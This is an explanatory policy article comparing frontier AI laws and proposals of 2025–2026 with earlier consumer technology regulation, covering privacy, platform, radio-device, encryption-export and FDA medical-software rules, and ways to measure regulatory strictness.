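# Comparing frontier AI regulation with earlier regulation of consumer digital technology

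## What is being compared?

Frontier AI regulation means the laws, bills and government practices that apply to the most capable general-purpose AI models and to the companies that train them. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), these laws centre on transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, which are documents setting out how a company will manage severe risks. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Members of Congress have drafted bills that would go further, and in June 2026 the White House set up a formally voluntary testing programme for new models.

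People on both sides of the argument over these measures like to compare AI with products that everybody knows, and they reach opposite conclusions.

### Two claims

Critics claim that frontier AI rules would be unprecedented for digital technology. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, is a prominent critic who makes this claim. In the institute's *Weekend Interview* of March 2025, he said he had never "seen this level of regulatory interest" in regulating a technology preemptively. That spring he told a House subcommittee that America had benefited because personal computing and the internet were "largely born free".

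His remark in the interview, though, is about how many people want to regulate AI, not how strict any particular rule is. He said 820 AI bills were pending. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills that state lawmakers introduced in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. Journalists call all of these bills "AI legislation", but they deal with deepfakes and biased decision-making software as well as rogue AI systems, so a large number of bills is weak evidence that frontier developers face unusually strict law.

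Supporters of regulation claim that AI is regulated less than everyday goods. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told an audience in September 2023 that "even sandwiches are much more regulated than AI systems" (Fortune, 2023). Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has since made the same comparison. In Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, an interview from July 2026, he imagines opening a sandwich shop in New York. A health inspector finds 18 rats in the kitchen and forbids him to sell anything. Tegmark offers instead to release an AI girlfriend for 11-year-olds and an AI that can help terrorists make bioweapons, and the inspector has to admit that both are legal.

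Tegmark's story understates how much law already applies to AI. By July 2026 California's frontier law, SB 53, was in force, and the state had also enacted a law on companion chatbots, which Curl and Rozenshtein list among the responses to chatbots that encourage teenagers to harm themselves. Older law applies too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in 2023, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books" (quoted in Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*). Still, none of these laws gives an official a power like the inspector's to close the kitchen on the spot, so the story is right on that narrower but important point.

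The two claims sound like flat contradictions, but both could be true. Thierer compares AI with computers and the internet, and he is mostly worried about rules that legislators have proposed. Tegmark compares AI with food, cars and medicines, and he is talking about the law today. A frontier model might well face stricter rules than a search engine and looser ones than a sandwich shop. (Whether sandwiches are a sensible yardstick for AI is a separate dispute, as is the choice of criteria for calling one rule "stricter" than another.)

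### Terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were two that Washington argued about in mid-2026. "Highest capability" is hard to write into a statute, so legislators use the amount of computation used in training, the model's measured abilities, or the size of the developer as proxies. SB 53, for example, counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 operations.

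Consumer digital technology means devices, software and online services that companies offer to the public, such as phones, apps, search engines and social networks. It overlaps with frontier AI. ChatGPT, for example, is a consumer product built on a frontier model, and consumer law already applies to the product. In 2023, Brookings noted that Google offered its chatbot Bard in 180 countries but not in the EU or Canada, reportedly because of their privacy rules. Frontier AI laws instead regulate the model and its developer, whatever product the model is used in.

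A licence is legally required permission to carry out an activity or release a product, which an authority can refuse or withdraw. An American television station needs one from the Federal Communications Commission to use its frequencies. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate for an agency that would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities". Registration is much milder, because a company has to tell an authority who it is and what it does but does not need the authority's consent. Data brokers, which trade in personal information, register with the state of California every year, for example.

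In an audit, an outside party checks whether a company meets a stated standard and reports an opinion. New York City requires employers to get one if they use AI to screen job applicants.

"Access requirement" is the term most likely to cause confusion, because it has two nearly opposite meanings. It can mean inspection access, a duty to let regulators, auditors or researchers see a company's systems, data or records. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, discusses a proposal of this type, under which developers would have to submit each model to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before release. CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could launch it if CAISI missed its deadline. "Access requirement" can also mean a use restriction, a rule that limits who may use a product, for instance by nationality, age or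 verified identity. For example, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), OpenAI appeared in June 2026 to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request.

### Launch first, answer later

Lawyers distinguish ex ante rules, which apply before a company releases a product, from ex post rules, which authorities or courts enforce after harm or a breach. Curl and Rozenshtein class licences, testing before release and limits on a model's capabilities as ex ante, and incident reports and content takedown orders as ex post. Liability in the courts is partly both, because a victim collects compensation after the harm, but the prospect of paying it makes a company more careful beforehand.

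The case for acting early is strongest when the harm can't be undone or arrives too fast for a regulator to respond. But acting early requires predicting the harm, which is difficult for a technology with as many uses as AI, and a rule based on a bad prediction will restrict a lot of harmless activity. Waiting lets lawmakers learn from what goes wrong. Under ex ante rules, developers pay for compliance and typically pass the cost on to their customers, whereas under ex post rules, victims bear the loss until a court or regulator gets them compensation, which may never happen for people without lawyers.

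An ex ante rule does not have to require a regulator's approval. Many digital laws bind a company from the day it launches, or earlier, without an official reviewing the product first. The company must assess its own risks or obtain its users' consent, and the regulator steps in later if something seems wrong. A critic who equates ex ante regulation with licensing overlooks these laws.

In the United States, developers have generally been able to release software and internet services without asking any agency for permission, and answer for harm later. Phones are a partial exception because their radios need approval. In an article on the website of Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, Thierer describes the US regime for computing as "much more ex-post and responsive in character". Defenders of this approach call it permissionless innovation and contrast it with the precautionary principle,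 under which an innovator has to show that a product is safe before selling it. The R Street Institute's *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023) treats the freedom to try new things without bureaucratic permission as a condition of a healthy innovation culture. The idea has also had support inside government. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law journal article, cites a 2014 paper in which Maureen Ohlhausen, then an FTC commissioner, called for "regulatory humility" towards the internet.

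The default was to launch first and answer for harm later, but social networks in the US have not had to answer for a large class of harms. Since 1996, a provision known as Section 230 has shielded online services there from most liability for what their users post.

Both camps accept this history but disagree about how it turned out. Thierer credits the default with a digital economy that produced more than $4 trillion of gross output in 2022. Brookings blames the same decades of self-regulation for invasions of privacy, market concentration and the manipulation of users, and quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal: "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media." Barrington (2025), in *Generative AI is Neither Too Unprecedented Nor Too New to Regulate*, goes further and treats the claim that AI is "unprecedented" as a myth that technology companies cultivate to escape accountability. She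 argues that AI systems are software products and need standards, testing and liability "just like every other high-impact industry". But she bases this on industries such as nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, whose rules have mostly not applied to software. Her proposal would therefore break with the way American law has treated software, as Thierer complains, but that doesn't settle whether the default is worth keeping.

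### The earlier digital laws

The default has gradually weakened, more in Europe than in the United States. The main comparators for frontier AI are five bodies of law, all in force.

The oldest of these laws is the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which Congress passed in 1998. It covers websites and apps aimed at children under 13 or that knowingly collect their data. Operators must get a parent's verifiable consent before they collect a child's personal information.

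The US has no general federal privacy law for adults, so the FTC polices technology companies case by case under its power to act against unfair and deceptive practices. A case often ends in an order that binds only that company, typically for 20 years. The order may require the company to run a privacy programme and pay for regular outside assessments, as the order Facebook accepted in 2019 does.

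The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to nearly every organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever it is based. An organisation must have a legal basis for each use of the data, and individuals can ask to see, correct or delete what it holds on them.

The EU's Digital Services Act, fully applicable since February 2024, deals with illegal content and other risks on online services, from web hosts to marketplaces and social networks. Its strictest duties apply to very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the risks they create for society, undergo a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to data.

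The UK's Online Safety Act became law in 2023, and its main safety duties took effect in stages during 2025. The Act requires search engines and services where users share content to assess and reduce the risks of illegal material and of harm to children. Ofcom, the communications regulator, supervises their compliance.

None of the five makes government permission a general condition of launching an online service.

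### Same jurisdiction, same legal status

Comparisons between a frontier AI rule and these laws should be made within the same jurisdiction and between measures with the same legal status, whether in force, passed but not yet in effect, proposed, or voluntary. Mixing jurisdictions or legal statuses can easily produce an alarming or reassuring result.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models, put a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. The draft looks far more ambitious than COPPA, but COPPA is law and the draft is not, and ambitious bills often fail or are weakened before they pass. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a major AI bill in 2024 and a year later signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. The same caution applies to the *FRONTIER Act*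 (2026), a House of Representatives bill for federal oversight of frontier AI, whose text dates from July.

A proposal is best compared with other proposals, so the idea that Washington should license AI belongs beside similar proposals for consumer technology. In 2023 Senator Lindsey Graham suggested licences for social media platforms. Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* attacked his idea together with Altman's proposal to license AI. The same year Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch introduced a bill to create a federal Digital Platform Commission. Congress enacted neither idea. Among enacted laws, COPPA is best compared with the state frontier AI laws in California, in force since January 2026, and in New York and Illinois, passed but not in effect until the start of 2027.

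Mixing jurisdictions distorts the comparison just as badly. A US bill requiring yearly audits of frontier developers would look ordinary beside the EU's Digital Services Act but new beside US federal law, under which a social network usually faces outside assessments only after the FTC has brought a case against it. Both observations are correct because they compare the bill with different bodies of law. Thierer told another House committee in 2025 that the European approach treats technology entrepreneurs as "guilty until proven innocent". That view is hard to reconcile with a belief that strict regulation of digital technology has no precedent anywhere, so his claim has to be about the United States. The relevant jurisdiction is where a company offers its product, and American developers that sell in Europe are subject to both sets of rules.

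Legal status is sometimes disputed. In May, Castro (2026) argued in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* against requiring government approval before release, which was then only a proposal, though he accepted that the cybersecurity worries behind it were legitimate. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up the testing programme for frontier models. Section 3(c) of the order, quoted by hightechir in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

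Critics with very different politics think the order is less voluntary in practice than its text says. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, agrees with Thierer on this point, calling the arrangement "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime" and the president's authority over releases "unprecedented". A commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls the process "supposedly" voluntary. hightechir offers an explanation: the government helps choose which partners get early access to a model, and the benchmark that decides whether the order covers a model is classified, so a developer has to take part to find out.

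The Foundation for American Innovation commentary offers the most concrete evidence, reporting that the administration revoked public access to Anthropic's model Fable because of security fears. That is closer to Tegmark's health inspector than anything in the state laws. The order should therefore be described as voluntary in its text but, according to its critics, close to compulsory in practice. The practice is also hard to compare with any statute because, in the commentary's words, "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed".

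## Which criteria could settle the comparison?

One law can be stricter than another in several ways. A law can bind very few companies but cost each of them a lot of money, or it can set enormous fines for breaking a rule that is easy to follow. Six criteria cover most of what people mean by "stricter": scope, timing, intrusion, official discretion, penalties and cost.

### The six criteria

Scope is the range of firms, products and users that a rule covers. Measuring it means reading the law's definitions and thresholds, then counting who meets them. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at Governor Newsom's request, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". They want lawmakers to be able to change both a threshold's value and what it measures, because a threshold that covers five developers today may cover fifty in a few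 years.

Timing means when a duty first applies: before training, before release, at launch, or only after harm. Among ex ante rules, the most important difference is whether the company must wait for an answer before launching.

Intrusion is how far a rule reaches into a product's design and a company's internal systems. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025), the handbook its officials use to estimate the effects of new laws, gives the example of an air-quality law. The law requires factories to keep a register of their emissions and to keep pollution below a limit. A factory can keep the register without changing anything it makes, but it may need new filters to meet the limit. For AI, a duty to publish a safety framework resembles the register, and a duty to remove a dangerous capability from a model resembles the limit.

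Official discretion is an authority's freedom to decide what a rule requires and whether a company has met it. Measuring it means checking whether the law states a test in advance, sets the authority a deadline, requires reasons for a refusal and allows an appeal. Outsiders cannot do this properly for the June 2026 executive order because the benchmark is classified.

Penalties include more than fines. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995), which governs how US agencies collect information, the suspension or denial of a licence is also a penalty. The likelihood of enforcement matters as well, because a $10 million fine imposed on one offender in a hundred costs each offender $100,000 on average, while a $1 million fine imposed on half of offenders costs each an average of $500,000.

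The European Commission divides the direct costs of regulation into adjustment costs (changing what the company does), administrative costs (paperwork), charges such as fees, and "hassle costs" from waiting and delay. It also lists indirect costs, such as investments that companies never make. For a developer competing to release a model first, delay could be the largest cost. Yet the Commission leaves hassle costs out of most of its assessments because the category is poorly defined.

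These criteria overlap. A three-month wait for approval, for example, falls under both timing and cost, so scoring it under both counts it twice.

### Measuring paperwork

The best-developed tools measure administrative cost. The Standard Cost Model, which the European Commission uses, calculates the yearly cost of each duty by multiplying four numbers: the hourly labour rate, the hours the task takes, the number of businesses that must do it, and how many times a year each must do it. It then adds up the costs of all the duties.

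An analyst lists the new duties and who must perform them, then estimates how long they would take a "normally efficient" business. Suppose that 100,000 small companies must file a yearly form that takes an engineer 25 hours and a clerk 5 hours, at €60 and €30 an hour. Each form costs €1,650, so the duty costs €165 million a year. If the companies would have done 40% of this work anyway, the analyst subtracts that share as business as usual, and the remaining €99 million is the administrative burden. The Commission also subtracts the cost of any duties that the new law abolishes.

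The Standard Cost Model suits a tax form much better than a frontier AI law. When using it, the Commission excludes the cost of tests that a product must pass to get an authorisation. It also excludes most of the cost of a safety plan, apart from gathering information about risks and filing the document. Testing and safety planning are a large part of what frontier AI laws and bills require. The Commission counts them as other kinds of compliance cost, so they still appear in its assessments, but a Standard Cost Model figure understates the full cost of such a law.

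Another weakness is that the sum counts both licences and registrations as administrative duties, which differ only in the time and money they take. A licence application that an authority can refuse could therefore add less to the sum than a registration that it must accept.

Analysts also price outsourced work at a national average rate, as Torriti explains in a journal article on the model. That rate is reasonable for ordinary bookkeeping but probably far too low for the few specialists who can evaluate a frontier model.

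The American counterpart is the burden hour. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, federal agencies must estimate how long people will spend on each request for information. The Congressional Research Service's *Burden and the Paperwork Reduction Act* (2024) gives the formula as the number of respondents times the number of responses a year times the average time per response. Agencies then price the hours. According to *A guide to the Paperwork Reduction Act*, which the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs maintains, they should use four classes of labour, from clerks to executives, and add the cost of equipment and outside services.

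If a yearly report took each of five developers 2,000 hours, the total would be 10,000 burden hours. The federal government's total for fiscal 2023 was 10.5 billion hours, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *From cuts to costs*, so a heavy duty on five companies would be too small to change the rounded total.

Some duties would not appear in the total. The Act covers only federal agencies, so a state law like SB 53 does not by itself add burden hours. Requests to fewer than ten people or companies generally fall outside the Act, but under the Code of Federal Regulations a request to most of an industry is presumed to reach ten, so a questionnaire to every frontier developer might be covered. What officials learn by direct observation doesn't count either, nor does information that an agency demands while investigating a particular company, so a very intrusive FTC investigation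 of one social network can produce no burden hours.

The estimates can also be badly wrong. The American Action Forum, a think tank, quotes a correction in which the US tax authorities cut one estimate from 101,630,369 respondents at 8 hours each to 212 respondents at 20 minutes each. If everyone responds once, the total falls from about 813 million hours to about 71 hours. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees the system, accepts that measuring burden is "often difficult and imprecise in the absolute", but believes that agencies can measure changes reliably. Burden hours are therefore better for tracking one form over time than for ranking two regimes.

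### Counting words and scoring countries

RegData, a database of US federal regulation, measures the text of rules by counting five words and phrases in the Code of Federal Regulations: shall, must, may not, required and prohibited (McLaughlin, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023, *RegData U.S. 5.0 User's Guide*). Its software can combine the count with an estimate of how relevant each part of the code is to each industry. QuantGov, the project behind the database, considers counting these terms better than counting pages, since a programme can fill hundreds of pages but contain few obligations.

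Anyone can reproduce a count of obligations, but it gives every obligation the same weight. A ban on releasing a model without the agency's approval counts as one obligation, and so does a requirement that a developer print its address on its website.

The count can also fall without any relief for companies. In 2022 it dropped by 5,606, to 1,315,435, which surprised McLaughlin and colleagues because declines are rare. They traced most of the drop to two actions by the Environmental Protection Agency, which had moved requirements out of the code and into separate documents that the code refers to. Those requirements are still binding, but the count no longer includes them. It would likewise miss requirements that a short frontier AI statute left to long technical standards.

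Regulation counts also have a political history. Short's 2018 law review article, *The Trouble with Counting*, connects them to a long effort to show that the sheer quantity of regulation damages employment and competitiveness. Her argument also appeared in The Regulatory Review's *Cutting Through the Rhetoric of Cutting Red Tape* (2018), which warns that counting misrepresents the costs and benefits of regulation. The complaint about benefits is hard to answer, because a count of prohibitions does not record the harm they prevent.

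The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, scores the content of laws instead. Its product market regulation indicators score governments' answers to a long questionnaire from 0 to 6, with higher scores for rules that hinder competition more. Its digital services trade restrictiveness index runs from 0 (an open market) to 1 (a closed one) and covers matters such as cross-border data flows and online payments.

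Both indices are based on what rules do, which is a closer measure of strictness than a word count. But the OECD designed them to find obstacles to competition and trade. A yearly safety audit that applied equally to domestic and foreign developers might barely change either score, even if it was the most demanding duty in a country's digital law. The indices also rate countries and sectors, so it's hard to isolate one statute's effect on the scores.

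### When one regime clearly exceeds another

Some comparisons don't need an overall score. Regime A is clearly stricter than regime B if it is at least as strict on every criterion and stricter on at least one. Decision theorists call this dominance. For example, two imaginary bills might require the same developers to undergo the same yearly audit, with the same fines, but only one might also require government approval before release. That bill is stricter regardless of the relative importance of fines and timing.

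Such clear cases will be uncommon. If two regimes differed on all six criteria and each difference was an independent coin toss, one would dominate the other in only 2 of 64 cases, or about 3%. The true share should be larger because the criteria tend to move together. For example, a legislature worried enough to demand approval will probably set high fines too. Where neither regime dominates, the result depends on how much weight each criterion gets.

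Scope is an especially difficult criterion for frontier AI because legislators aim frontier laws at a handful of developers, whereas COPPA applies to a great many websites and apps. If wide coverage counts as strictness, neither SB 53 nor even a licence for frontier models could clearly exceed COPPA, whatever it demanded of the companies it covered. Narrow coverage alone would be a poor reason to reject the critics' argument.

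It is better to judge the burden on the whole economy separately from the burden on a company that the law covers. Scope is relevant only to the economy-wide burden, which leaves five criteria for judging the burden on a covered company. Critics who object to licences and supporters who bring up health inspectors are both talking mainly about the burden on a covered company.

### Total, per-firm and relative cost

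The same choice affects how to interpret a cost figure. In a hypothetical example, a broad law costs 1,000,000 firms $10,000 each, and a narrow law costs 5 firms $100 million each. The broad law costs 20 times as much in total ($10 billion against $500 million), but the narrow law costs 10,000 times as much per firm.

Dividing compliance costs by revenue can reverse the order again. Suppose the firms under the broad law average $200,000 in annual revenue, so compliance takes 5% of it. The five firms under the narrow law would pay 0.5% if they each had revenue of $20 billion, but 20% if they were younger companies with $500 million each.

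| Measure | Broad law | Narrow law | Heavier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $10 billion | $500 million | Broad |
| Cost per firm | $10,000 | $100 million | Narrow |
| Share of revenue, if the five firms have $20 billion each | 5% | 0.5% | Broad |
| Share of revenue, if the five firms have $500 million each | 5% | 20% | Narrow |

Since the narrow law costs each firm 10,000 times as much as the broad law, it is a heavier burden relative to revenue whenever its firms have less than 10,000 times the revenue, which here means less than $2 billion. The burden also varies a lot among firms covered by the same law. Under the broad law, a one-person business with revenue of $40,000 would pay 25% of it, while a supermarket chain would pay a negligible share.

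A frontier AI law could cost each developer more than any privacy law does, as a critic might argue, and still cost the economy far less, as a supporter might reply. The two would have to agree on whether to measure cost per developer or across the economy before the figures could settle their disagreement.

### Feasibility, proportionality and specificity

Scholars of AI regulation have mostly asked which rules would work rather than which are strictest, but their criteria still affect the comparison.

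In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues judge disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing by feasibility. A rule is technically feasible if the engineering needed to comply with it exists and experts agree on it. It is institutionally feasible if the government has the capacity to run it. When they wrote, experts disputed whether anyone could reliably watermark AI-written text, and no agency was in a position to audit AI systems or had the resources to do so.

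It is hard to score the strictness of an infeasible duty from the law's wording alone, because its effect depends on enforcement. A law that requires a watermark nobody can make, for example, amounts to a ban if the regulator enforces it and has no practical effect otherwise.

Guha and colleagues also find that familiar categories such as licensing and disclosure are malleable, which is a good reason to compare what rules do rather than what they are called. A "licence" that an agency grants to everyone who fills in a form is close to a registration. A "disclosure" rule is close to a licence if the agency can block a launch by rejecting what the company discloses.

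Bommasani and colleagues make proportionality the first principle of the California report, arguing that policy should balance the benefits of AI against its material risks. Proportionality is a test of whether a rule is justified. Aviation rules are much stricter than bicycle rules, and few people find them disproportionate. Someone could therefore support licensing frontier models while accepting that it would be stricter than any rule imposed on phones, because a frontier model could do more damage.

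A strict rule can also be aimed at the wrong thing. Guha and colleagues suggest that controls on laboratories and suppliers of raw materials might do more against bioweapons than controls on language models. If they are right, a licensing requirement for models could be both unusually strict and poorly justified.

The specificity of a regulation mainly affects how much discretion officials have. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a spectrum from broad principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure, to detailed rules, such as a requirement to test models with a particular protocol. Detailed rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce than principles, but they go out of date sooner and encourage box-ticking.

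Measured by word count, a one-line principle is less burdensome than a fifty-page protocol, but it leaves the developer to guess what the regulator will accept. Schuett and colleagues still recommend starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, and adding rules over time, partly because regulators don't yet know enough to write good ones. They assume that frontier developers can handle the uncertainty, which is plausible for a company with a large legal department but less so for a start-up that has just crossed the threshold.

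### Can an index be neutral?

Many people will distrust any attempt to add these things up into a single score, and they have some reason to. Deciding that a month's delay is as bad as a $10 million fine is a political judgement, and readers who see only the final score can't tell that anyone has made it.

The European Commission concedes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that "no 'objective value free' approach exists". It illustrates this with three imaginary policies that have the same initial cost but different later benefits. Analysts reduce the value of future benefits by a discount rate. Policy A ranks first at a rate of 1%, with a net value of 165, but last at 10%, with 69. The ranking changes only because the analyst gives future benefits less weight. RegData also involves a judgement of this kind, because treating every "must" as equal is a choice of weights.

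Defenders of an index reply that people who refuse to use one still weigh the criteria, but do so in their heads, where nobody can check. For complex cases, the Commission prefers multi-criteria analysis. An analyst lists the options in a table and keeps each criterion in its own units, such as dollars for fines and days for delays. The analyst can start with equal weights but must justify any others, and then varies the weights to see whether the ranking changes.

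The mathematics produces a consistent ranking once somebody has supplied the weights, but people disagree about the weights. The Commission therefore goes too far in claiming that the mathematics definitively answers the old complaint that unlike things can't be added together.

The method can show how much the disagreement matters. For example, a licensing regime might score 8 out of 10 on each of five criteria and 1 on scope, while a platform law scores 4 on each of the five and 9 on scope. With equal weights, the licensing regime is stricter, by about 6.8 to 4.8. If the other five criteria are still weighted equally, the order reverses only when scope gets more than a third of the total weight. Anyone who accepts the scores but denies that the licensing regime is stricter has to explain why scope deserves that much weight.

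## When have consumer digital products needed approval before sale?

Some digital products and services have needed approval before companies could offer them. In the United States, a company needs approval to sell a phone or an app that reads heart rhythms, or to hold and send its users' money. In the early 1990s, American firms needed an arms export licence to sell strong encryption software abroad. Thierer's phrase "largely born free" allows for such exceptions. How much they help the case for licensing AI depends on what triggered each requirement and how freely officials could refuse approval.

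### Phones and other radio devices

eCFR's *Marketing of Radio-frequency Devices*, a US federal regulation, prohibits marketing a radio-frequency device without a valid authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). "Marketing" includes advertising a device and importing it for sale. A radio-frequency device is anything that can emit radio energy, including phones, wifi routers and ordinary computers, whose circuits give off stray signals.

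There are two main routes. A phone needs certification, which means that an accredited laboratory tests it and the manufacturer then applies to a certification body, usually a private company that the FCC recognises. A desktop computer without wifi needs only a supplier's declaration, in which the manufacturer confirms that the machine meets the technical limits. Nobody has to approve the declaration, so the requirement is not really a licence for these computers.

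The marketing rule sets no deadline for a certification decision, but it lets manufacturers sign conditional sales contracts while they wait. Once the laboratory has finished testing and the application has been submitted, they can also ship phones to shops, with a label warning that nobody may display, operate or deliver them yet. If the application fails, the manufacturer must retrieve the phones immediately.

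The usual grounds for refusal are technical, such as interference with other radio users or too much radiation reaching the user's body. Since 2022 the FCC has also refused, on political grounds, to authorise new telecoms equipment from Huawei, ZTE and other companies that the government considers a security threat. In late 2025 it adopted a procedure for limiting older authorisations too, which lets it stop sales of a model it has already approved.

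The marketing rule dates from 1970, before the home computer. In 1979 the FCC set emission limits for computers, because they were disturbing television reception, and required certification for home models. Tandy stopped making its popular TRS-80 Model I in 1981 because it could not meet the limits. So early personal computing was a little less free than Thierer suggests. But the FCC regulated only the computer's stray signals, not the programs people would run on it.

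### Encryption as a weapon

Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition. A company needed a licence from the State Department to export it. The department consulted the National Security Agency and could refuse on grounds of national security or foreign policy. The arms regulations set no firm deadline for a decision, and courts could not review the government's choice to put an item on the munitions list.

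US export controls on encryption affected ordinary consumers. From 1992 the government quickly approved exports of mass-market software with weak, 40-bit keys, so Netscape made two editions of its web browser, one with strong encryption for Americans and one with weak encryption for everybody else. Americans could buy the strong edition at home without official permission. In 1995 a researcher in France broke the encryption on a message from the weak edition in eight days.

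In late 1996, when exporting commercial encryption required a licence, President Clinton moved it from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's export list. In January 2000 the department began to allow exports of most retail encryption products after a single technical review. In 2010 its Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the 30-day wait for technical review with an electronic registration and a yearly report for most mass-market products.

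A few products still have to wait. The current rule, BIS's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, last updated in February 2025, lets the makers of most consumer products classify their own software and export it straight away. But a company must submit a classification request for, among other things:

- high-capacity network equipment
- encryption source code that is not publicly available
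- tools that can attack or disrupt networks
- products that use "non-standard" cryptography, such as a messaging app with a secret, home-made cipher.

The company answers a technical questionnaire, and a coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters, reviews the request. If BIS has not objected after 30 days, the company may export. This rule is much more favorable to applicants than the old arms regime was.

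The wait can last longer than 30 days, because BIS can pause the count to get more information or for "any other reason necessary to ensure an accurate classification". It can also demand technical details after the 30 days, and suspend the company's right to use the exception if the company doesn't answer within 14 days. But for most of these products, the company can start selling to customers in a list of friendly countries as soon as it has filed the request. Patches and upgrades don't need a new request unless they change the encryption or another feature that affects eligibility.

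If a product fails the review, its maker can still export it if BIS grants an ordinary export licence. None of this applies to sales inside the United States.

### What the courts said about source code

The rulings in two cases from this period are too narrow to prove that the US Constitution forbids software licensing, though opponents of licensing often cite them as proof.

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish its source code, the human-readable form of a program, but the State Department told him he needed an arms licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled 2–1 for him in May 1999. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas. It also held that the export rules, which the Commerce Department had by then taken over, were an unconstitutional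 prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking.

The majority objected to how the licensing scheme worked. Officials had almost unlimited discretion, and applicants had no firm deadline for a decision and no prompt review by a judge. The judges were applying standards from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling later in 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government rewrote the rules before the rehearing. A district judge dismissed what was left of the case in 2003, after the government indicated that it would not enforce the rules against Bernstein's work.

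Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas" about programming. That holding still stands. But the court added that code also performs functions, which the government may regulate if the regulation serves an important enough interest unrelated to suppressing expression. Because the export rules he had challenged had just changed, the court sent the case back without deciding whether they were constitutional.

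Neither court decided whether a government may require a licence to sell a finished program to consumers. Both men wanted to publish code for other people to study, and were challenging an export rule that treated posting code online as exporting it. The *Bernstein* majority ruled only on source code and declined to say that all software is expressive. Neither court had reason to consider the weights of an AI model, the billions of numbers that training produces, which people can run but can hardly read.

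The *Bernstein* reasoning, if another court adopted it, would probably threaten a vague licensing scheme more than a precise one. A law with a written test, a short deadline and a quick appeal would avoid most of what the majority disliked. A scheme with a classified benchmark, like the one behind the June 2026 executive order, would be harder to defend if it were compulsory and the court thought that releasing a model was speech, but both conditions are very uncertain.

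### Medical software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA can therefore regulate one function of a watch as a medical device but not the others. Apple had been selling its Watch for more than three years before it asked the FDA to authorise an electrocardiogram (ECG) app, which records the heart's electrical activity.

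Any new type of device automatically falls into class III, the strictest of three classes, and needs full premarket approval, whatever its risk. A company can instead ask the FDA for "De Novo" classification, a procedure for new devices of lower risk. The FDA then has 120 days to decide. It puts the device in class II if it can write specific conditions that give "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. Otherwise the device stays in class III.

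The FDA's final order on Apple's ECG app, in the Federal Register (2022), lists the conditions the maker must meet. It must test the app clinically, analyse the hazards in its software, and show that people can use the app correctly after reading only the label and can understand from the result when to see a doctor. These conditions are far more intrusive than the FCC's test of a phone because they cover the algorithm and how users interpret its results.

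Later products of the same type can use a lighter procedure called 510(k), in which the maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Premarket Notification Procedures* (2015) requires the maker to notify the agency at least 90 days before it starts selling. FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* explains that the maker must also wait for a letter clearing the device, even if the 90 days have passed.

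Apple's own applications show how much the wait can vary:

| Apple feature | FDA received request | FDA decided | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG app | 14 August 2018 | 11 September 2018 | 28 |
| Irregular rhythm notification | 9 August 2018 | 11 September 2018 | 33 |
| Second ECG app, by the lighter procedure | 8 June 2020 | 8 October 2020 | 122 |
| Hearing aid software | 4 December 2023 | 12 September 2024 | 283 |

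The second ECG app, whose dates come from RegDataLab's *510(k) K201525*, took more than four times as long as the first, despite the supposedly easier route. The hearing aid software took more than twice the 120-day limit. Apple may have been responsible for some of that time, because the approved plan for future software changes did not reach the agency until July 2024, seven months into the review, according to the FDA's decision letter (2024).

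These figures also leave out the work a company does before it applies. The file the FDA (2018) released on the irregular rhythm feature includes a clinical report by Apple, dated two days before the agency received the request. The data came from people who enrolled in a heart study between November 2017 and June 2018. The feature took more than nine months to reach the market from the start of that study, and the official review took only about a tenth of that time.

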